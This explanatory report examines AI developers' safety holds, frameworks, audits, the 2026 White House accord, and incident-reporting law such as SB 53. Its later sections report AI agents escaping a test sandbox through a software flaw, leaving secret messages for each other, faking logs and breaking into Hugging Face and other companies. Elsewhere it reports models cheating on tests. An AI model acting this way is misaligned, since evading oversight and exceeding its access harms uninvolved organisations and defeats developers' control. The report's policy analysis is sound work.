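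Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, argues that outsiders could not know Anthropic's delay had happened, because they never saw the original November date and will not see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when it is satisfied. The post still accepts that something moved, because Anthropic disclosed the delay in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. The prospectus described a decision to put off pretraining "for more than a month" to guard against theft, and listed it among the risks to investors. A company that lies in a prospectus can face legal penalties, so the best outside evidence for this voluntary delay is a mandatory disclosure, although the law requiring it is meant to protect shareholders and does not deal with AI safety.

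The prospectus also makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay to please the public after its flotation, because the company had made the decision at least a month earlier and described it to investors as a possible cost. But Anthropic plainly chose when to publicise the delay. Tech Trenches notes that the products due that autumn appeared on schedule, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and the two new models in November.

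Estimates of the delay's effect differ widely. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the delay into its own model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the median result, dangerous capabilities arrived two or three days later, and thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

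Both can be right, because Anthropic may lose six weeks of sales of its next model while its researchers keep making discoveries they can use when training starts. The group's figure depends on uncertain forecasts, and because the group wants a full pause, it is inclined to find small measures inadequate. Its reasoning is still persuasive, because delaying one stage of the work does not stop the rest. The evaluation organization METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

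The AI Futures Project is more positive about the 14-day wait. The group expects that if Anthropic kept to it for every new model as AI took over more of the research, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Each wait would delay the research that leads to the next model, so the delays would add up. However, Anthropic has only promised an experiment, and the rule exempts work on safety, security and alignment. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as that work and what counts as capabilities research. The two do overlap, since a better way of training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful.

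Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, but a major index provider was adding them to its global indexes at the close, which forced some funds to buy. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

### Holds that never happened

Half the decisions in the table date from August to November 2026, after AI models had broken into other companies' systems and the European Commission had gained the power to have models withdrawn. Those decisions were voluntary but came under outside pressure, like Firestone's recall. They also came close together, as car recalls do, and a developer has less to fear from admitting a problem when its main rival is calling for the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic was under less outside pressure when it restricted Mythos in April.

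A developer that releases a model it should have held has no reason to say so. The testers' doubts about GPT-4o became public only because the update failed so visibly that OpenAI had to explain it. If the update had irritated users slightly less, it might have stayed in use, and nobody outside the company would have known about the objections. In Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while in the same scenarios xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Both xAI and Google released those models. A high rate of cheating in tests does not prove that a model is too dangerous to sell, but the differences suggest that developers set very different standards. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore not evidence of how its competitors decide.

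A company's own list of its holds has the same limitation. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticised Anthropic's response to a dispute over an AI safety bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially and made AI safer, and conceded that it could have handled some of Calvin's points better. The list included the delay to Mythos and safeguards against biological weapons so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company, but adds that at other times it does not. Nine examples chosen by the chief executive do not show how often each happens. Amodei does not ask the public to rely on them, and wrote in the November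 essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

A company can still use a model that it holds back from the public, and the longer it keeps its best models to itself, the less outsiders know about what it is using. Anthropic's staff had Mythos for about six weeks before the public learned what it could do. Under the new rule, Anthropic may use a model to help develop its successors after 14 days, even if it never sells the model.

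## Whether AI developers have kept their promises to hold back

Well before they announced most of these holds, the leading AI developers had promised governments that they would take care with dangerous models. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies had signed by July 2024. They promised to test their models, protect the weights from theft and publish what the models could and could not do. The White House presented the agreement as a way to make sure products were safe before release, but none of the specific commitments required a company to hold back a model that did badly in its tests.

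At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies agreed to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. They promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those levels, according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains that they were to publish the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company chose its own limits, and no government could penalise a company for ignoring them.

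### From a promise to a decision

A safety framework turns this promise into a procedure. The company tests a model for a dangerous ability, compares the result with a limit it set beforehand, and decides whether its safeguards are good enough to continue. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets a limit at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make chemical or biological weapons. A model that may have passed this limit needs filters that block dangerous answers, and stronger protection for its weights.

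The test that decides when a developer must hold back is often the weakest part of its promise. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic says it has applied the stricter safeguards in these doubtful cases, a more cautious response than McDonnell Douglas or GM gave to ambiguous warnings.

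The company's leaders make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. The board and the Trust must also approve the decision only when the case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger its rivals already pose. OpenAI's April 2025 framework is similar. An internal safety group advises, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the process. At both companies, the person with the final say on a hold is usually also responsible for revenue.

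### How Anthropic changed its own rules

Anthropic's promises are the easiest to trace, because it published its framework before its main rivals did and keeps the old versions on its website. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written soon after the framework's first version came out in September 2023, most emphasized the company's commitment to pause training larger models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures.

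Those procedures were grouped into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The models of 2023 needed ASL-2 safeguards, and the next dangerous generation would need ASL-3. Anthropic had not yet worked out ASL-4 but promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". This would have prevented it from building a model before deciding which safeguards the next one would need.

Anthropic removed that promise in March 2025. It said that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and that it would instead reconsider all its limits whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of abandoning one of its earliest promises. It also pointed out that the website's main version history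 did not mention the removal, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one did set ability limits for ASL-4. However, it had not published the detailed warning tests it had originally promised to have ready before training an ASL-3 model.

This was one of several rules that Anthropic loosened at about the time they became difficult to follow.

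| Rule | Change | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | Extended to six months in October 2024 | The latest tests had been three days late |
| Define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 | Removed in March 2025 | The first ASL-3 model came out in May 2025 |
| Protect ASL-3 weights from sophisticated insiders | Removed on 14 May 2025 | The first ASL-3 model came out eight days later |
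| Pause unless safeguards are adequate | Dropped in February 2026 | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had passed a limit on AI research ability |

Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some were good. It disclosed the late tests itself and said the extra three days had made them better. It excluded sophisticated insiders because few employees could steal the weights, and because it thought weapon-makers were much more likely to trick the model into answering than to steal it. A company will look hardest at a rule when it is about to apply, so the timing does not prove a bad motive. But the timing does mean that outsiders could not rely on a rule still being in place when it would have made a difference.

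The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In the 2025 version, Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious list of measures for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

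Anthropic gave several reasons for easing its safety restrictions. Ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade others to act, and the federal government had moved slowly. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards needed for more powerful models, such as protection of weights against the most capable foreign intelligence services. Finally, if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member's objection to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

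In the post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before breaking the old rule, but argued that people had relied on the promise when making important decisions, and that withdrawing it would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another's promises. In a second post, thezvi called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and that public goals work better.

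Anthropic's argument is persuasive for harm that rivals could also cause. Holding back a model that is good at designing weapons achieves little if another company is about to publish one that is equally good at it. The argument is much less persuasive for harm that comes from Anthropic's own model, such as a break-in during a test, because a pause would prevent that harm whatever anyone else did. The old promise covered both kinds of harm, and Anthropic could have kept it for the second.

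Anthropic has kept some of its newer, softer promises. It set a target of January 2027 for developing an automated method that could match all the outsiders it pays to find ways around its weapons filters. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached that goal in October, almost three months early. The work is useful, but meeting a goal of this kind does not require the company to give up a sale.

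Anthropic dropped its pause commitment without ever having held back a model under it. A later revision confirmed that Anthropic can still pause whenever it sees fit. But nobody outside the company could have predicted the hold on Claude Mythos Preview from Anthropic's written promises, or insisted on it.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

The February policy still promises delays in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. The first is when Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that could dramatically speed up research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it comes to believe it has lost its lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own precautions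 are at least as good as theirs.

The two promises do not cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The first promise lapses in a close race, and the second lapses if even one rival is careless. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a close runner-up makes the leader cut its precautions.

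Other developers wrote similar exceptions a year earlier. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google's framework of February 2025 said more vaguely that the company's use of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

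Meta built its exception into the limit. Its framework of the same month promised to hold back a model that would significantly help someone towards causing a catastrophe, and to stop developing one that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Meta judged both against what people could already do with existing tools. Once a competitor had released an equally capable model, Meta's would add much less, so the limit could loosen without a decision by Meta.

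OpenAI's version is the best of these clauses because the company has to announce when it uses the exception. They all have a reasonable purpose, but the Seoul promise made no exception for what competitors do. The promise did allow companies' methods to evolve with the science, so lawyers could argue about whether the clauses break it, but they do make it weaker than it sounded in May 2024.

### What audits have measured

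The most systematic check on any of these promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which covers the commitments made in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find faults. For each of the 16 signatories, they searched for evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports.

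The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, and each scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The scores measure published evidence, so a company could have kept a promise and still scored zero. This is quite likely for security, where a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. Apple also signed only five months before the cut-off, and Wang and colleagues accept that some commitments made little sense for some signatories, such as protecting weights at companies that mostly don't develop models. The low average is therefore better evidence of poor disclosure than of broken promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on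 what they have done, including what they changed because of the promise.

None of the 30 indicators measures whether a company ever held a model back. OpenAI's 83% shows that it documents its testing well, but is little evidence of how it responds when a test goes badly.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) comes closer to answering that question. It scored the frameworks that 12 companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria based on how older safety-critical industries manage risk. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and nearly all the frameworks lacked a stated level of ability at which the company would pause development. The criteria are demanding, but this gap is serious because the frameworks were meant to carry out a promise not to develop certain models.

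In December 2025, a panel of independent experts graded eight developers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against a race to superintelligence. No company scored above a C+. The panel found that none had a solid strategy for controlling the superhuman systems they were trying to build, according to Mediafax's *Practicile de siguranță ale companiilor de inteligență artificială nu respectă standardele globale*. The grades should be treated with some caution because of the institute's own views, but the companies' published plans do little to contradict the panel's finding about control.

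### An outside test of Anthropic's judgement

Checking whether a company has judged a danger correctly is much harder than checking whether a safety test was three days late, because an outsider needs to see the company's evidence. Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish such evidence in risk reports every three to six months. The policy's February version required an outside review only if a report covered models able to speed up research dramatically and also left out information that an expert would need. Anthropic said then that its models did not yet require a review, but that it was running trials.

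In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on AI automating research. It then published an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

METR's second review, published on 20 October, covered misalignment risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, had based its case on several claims, including that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from their known faults was low. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low, up from very low in its previous report.

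METR's best guess was that this conclusion was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

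Anthropic deserves credit for showing a critic unflattering evidence and letting it publish the result. No manufacturer in the aviation or car cases did as much before an accident. But the finding is worrying for anyone relying on the company's judgement. Its models' limited ability is the one safeguard that Anthropic is working to remove. A company whose methods might miss a rise in risk could release a dangerous model in good faith, like the overconfident developer that Guerreiro and colleagues describe.

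### Whether staff can object

Employees often see a danger first, as Applegate did at Convair. Whether they can stop a release depends partly on what happens to those who complain.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was done, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or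 speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The public statements do not settle who is right. A company that shares secrets with outside evaluators needs rules about how its staff do so, and a serious breach could justify dismissal. The dispute was about contact with an evaluator rather than a particular release, so it is only indirect evidence about release decisions. OpenAI had abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra less than two weeks earlier, so its safety staff evidently have some influence.

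Whichever account is true, the case may still discourage others from being candid with evaluators such as METR, which depend on what developers' staff tell them. An AI researcher who is unsure how much to tell an evaluator now has a reason to say less, whereas a pilot who reports a mistake to NASA knows in advance what the waiver covers.

Anthropic has put more of its protections in writing. Staff can report a breach of the scaling policy anonymously, the board receives a summary every quarter, and the company promises not to retaliate or use contracts that stop people from raising safety concerns. In March 2026 it published an expanded version of these rules, with an informal way to ask whether something might be a breach. But the procedure is for reporting breaches of the policy, and the policy no longer requires a pause in most situations, so an employee who thinks a model should be held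 may have no breach to report.

### The accord with President Trump

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the newest promise on 29 September 2026, a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Trump praised the companies for "self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

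Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company will have controls that monitor its models during training and use, for instance to stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team will check that the controls work and fix any problems. An external auditor will independently assess the controls, and a committee of independent directors will receive reports from both the team and the auditor. AP notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to.

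The accord is narrower than the Seoul promise in that it sets no level of risk above which a company must hold a model back. It also has fewer signatories. Microsoft and Amazon joined both earlier agreements but are not among the six. But the accord provides for an outside auditor, which neither earlier agreement did in this form. Wang and colleagues had criticised the 2023 commitments because nobody monitored whether companies kept them. An auditor partly answers that criticism, but the company hires the auditor, who reports to its board, and the public may never see the findings.

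The accord had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, at a meeting with the task force Trump had set up to oversee AI policy. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes softer wording for the directors, who "will aim" to meet by the same date to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

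The accord creates no penalties and gives the government no new power to block a model, as Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* explains. The text states only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". After the East Palestine derailment, the freight railways made a promise under similar pressure and largely failed to keep it. The AI companies' promise is easier to keep because hiring an auditor costs them little and does not limit what they can sell.

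Existing law may give the accord some force. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, said in October that the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done their work. He mentioned product-liability law as one way to hold them to account, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Another vice chair, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory that falsely claimed to have passed an audit would be taking a legal risk.

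Competition law could also make a joint hold risky. Under the accord, signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards, which Crowell & Moring warns may raise competition concerns. Private plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to slow development. A company that holds back alone avoids that risk, but its rivals may carry on. If an auditor reports that a model's controls are failing, the accord lets the company decide whether to keep selling it.

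## What AI developers have disclosed, and what the law makes them report

An auditor hired under the White House accord will report to the AI company's own directors, while companies that run self-driving cars must report crashes to the federal government. NHTSA introduced that requirement in 2021, more than four years before any American law required reports about general-purpose AI.

### Self-driving cars

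NHTSA's Standing General Order of June 2021 covers driverless cars as well as driver-assistance systems that a person has to supervise, such as Tesla's Autopilot. The original order gave a company one day to report a serious crash if the system had been on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. A crash counted as serious if it killed anyone, sent anyone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. The company had to send an update ten days after learning of the crash. Operators of driverless cars also had to report minor crashes every month.

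Companies must report these crashes whether or not they think their software was to blame. A carmaker therefore can't avoid a report by deciding that nothing was wrong with the car, as an aircraft maker sometimes can under 14 CFR 21.3. NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, and they no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed a tow.

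The best-known breach of the order was by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, within the deadline, but omitted the dragging from both that report and the ten-day update.

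Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Staff relied on a video to show officials what had happened. A poor internet connection interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead anyone.

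California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and in November the company recalled all 950 of its cars to change how the software behaved after a crash. California's utilities regulator later fined Cruise $112,500, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. These were small sums for GM, which had put billions into Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage, and GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

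Cruise was not candid, despite its duty to report the crash. But because of that duty, officials had a written account to compare with the video, and grounds for a penalty when the two didn't match. It also helped that the crash took place on a public street, in front of witnesses.

The order covers only crashes, so it does not apply when a driverless car blocks an ambulance without touching anything. In July 2026, NHTSA complained to developers of a "clear pattern" of such interference with emergency services. California responded in September with a law that expands reporting for driverless cars and requires companies to warn local governments of systemwide failures. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) notes that most of the law does not apply until July 2028.

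### The duties on general-purpose AI

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American law to require incident reports about general-purpose models. Frontier developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, known as Cal OES. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
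- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

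Only the deception clause covers events that have hurt nobody. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to tell California until somebody was injured as a result.

The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must instead tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The shorter deadline applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. A model that has escaped its developer's control and is about to hurt someone for the first time does not meet the loss-of-control clause until the injury happens.

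California's Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to report for up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The penalty applies only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but face no fine under the Act if they don't.

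New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An early version would have banned some releases. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, the final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition, so any gap in California's wording also exists in the other two states' laws. No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

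The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. One applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. The other applies to general-purpose models classified as posing "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones.

| Duty | Applies from | Deadline | Who receives the report | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Cal OES, or an emergency authority for the 24-hour notice | Only certain cases of deception |
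| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | August 2025, with penalties possible from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| EU, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | National authorities | No |

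For general-purpose models, a code of practice that most leading developers have signed defines "undue delay" with fixed deadlines. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that their model has led to, and lists cyberattacks as an example. The code is voluntary, but following it is the easiest way for a company to show that it is obeying the Act. On this point the European duties are clearer than California's, although they apply only after a breach has happened.

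### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated system whose only route to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how they moved between machines in OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, might hold the test answers, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

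| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
| 9–13 July | The agents take about 17,600 hacking actions on the internet and enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has broken in |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 10 August | Cal OES tells legislators that the case did not meet SB 53's threshold |
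| Late August | METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, publish their findings |

The dates and number of actions in July come from the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for legislators. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. OpenAI says it contacted law enforcement and other authorities, but the exact timing is not public. In August, a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, including those on how it discovered the incident, according to City & State PA (2026).

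Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators that OpenAI had noticed similar behaviour in the weeks before the attack but had not corrected it in time. Mission Local reports that METR's investigators found a message board on which the agents left one another secret messages. Around 1,200 agents discovered it and about 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

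After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. It disclosed them on 30 July, nine days after the announcement. Kyla Guru of Anthropic described them at the same hearing as Snow, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Claude did not have to break out of anything, because the company running the test had left an internet connection open by mistake, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it had none. The organisations had names very similar to those of the fictional targets. Guru said that Anthropic stopped the tests, notified the organisations and asked an outside group to review the incidents.

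Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by 9 September. Its own review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), judged that the models were reckless and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

In July, KQED warned that the silence of Google, Meta and others did not mean they had avoided similar incidents. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

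California law required none of these disclosures, according to Cal OES. European law may have required one from OpenAI, which has signed the code of practice. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, and the attack looks like the kind of breach that signatories must report within five days. But the Act is mainly about models that companies have placed on the European market, and it isn't clear how it applies to a developer's internal experiment. The Commission also could not impose penalties until 2 August.

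### Why California's law did not apply

Snow said at the hearing that the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold", but did not go through the clauses. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had gone through them in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, and their reading explains most of why the case fell below the threshold.

The theft clause doesn't apply, because nobody took or altered a model's weights. The loss-of-control clause doesn't apply either, because nobody was killed or injured, though OpenAI arguably did lose control of its models. The models' conduct closely matches the catastrophic-harm clause, since they carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control, but the damage to Hugging Face was nowhere near the $1 billion threshold.

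The remaining clause, on deception, has three conditions. First, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought it was uncertain whether this had happened, because the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. A month later, METR's report described faked logs and secret messages, which makes it much easier to show that this condition was met.

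The second condition is that the deception happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion is narrower than KQED suggested when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, not whether they would deceive it or attack a real company. The same distinction applies to an experiment on an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, in which a researcher challenged the model to escape from an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, and then reached the wider internet on its own. The exclusion would cover the escape that the researcher asked for, but perhaps not what the model did next.

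The hardest condition to meet is that the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. This clause concerns the danger that the behaviour reveals, however little damage it has done so far. Arnold and Llerena reasonably considered this event too remote from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. But hundreds of agents had secretly coordinated an attack on a company that had nothing to do with the test, and the same behaviour could plausibly cause a catastrophe if aimed at a bank or a hospital network.

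California's conclusion was therefore defensible in early August but looks weaker after METR's report. The deception clause received little attention at the hearing. The Assembly's briefing paper described SB 53 as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and left out deception. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, mentioned only injuries and money when she discussed the threshold with Snow.

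Anthropic's cases are further from the threshold for mandatory reporting. Its review found no concealment, so they don't meet the first condition of the deception clause. Guru also said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with non-frontier models but doesn't require it, even if those models do the same damage.

A deeper problem with the clause is that the developer has to reach a conclusion about its model before it owes the state any information. Boeing was in the same position over the disabled warning on the 737 MAX. Arnold and Llerena point out that nobody can judge whether a model was deceptive, or what its behaviour shows about future risk, without the kind of detail that a report is supposed to supply.

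There is a case for a high reporting threshold. A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, so a duty to report every attempt could overwhelm a small state office with trivial cases. The FAA's first draft would have created a similar problem by making the failure of a single rivet reportable. But a model's unauthorised entry into another company's systems is neither trivial nor hard to define, and a legislator could make it reportable without mentioning deception.

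### What a report would have contained

Even if the law had covered the Hugging Face case, California might have learned very little. A report under SB 53 must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but does not have to. NHTSA, by contrast, required an update after ten days, and Cruise's second omission counted against it.

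OpenAI's public statement contained more than this, and the company made it well within the 15 days the law would have allowed. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more useful to the state than anything it would receive under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena list questions a better law would make a developer answer, including how secure the sandbox was, how long it took to notice the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and how quickly it told those affected. They would give developers more time to report many incidents, including ones like this. Where a quick report would interfere with containing the harm, they suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report later. They also want officials to have powers to investigate, because authorities often won't know which details they need until after a serious event.

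The public would have learned even less, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Cal OES may share them with other agencies, the Governor, legislators and the federal government, but it must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets and security. A detailed public account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it, but secrecy means that other developers may not hear of a fault their own models share. Anthropic searched its logs because of OpenAI's public disclosure. A confidential report to Cal OES would not have prompted that search unless the agency had passed on the warning.

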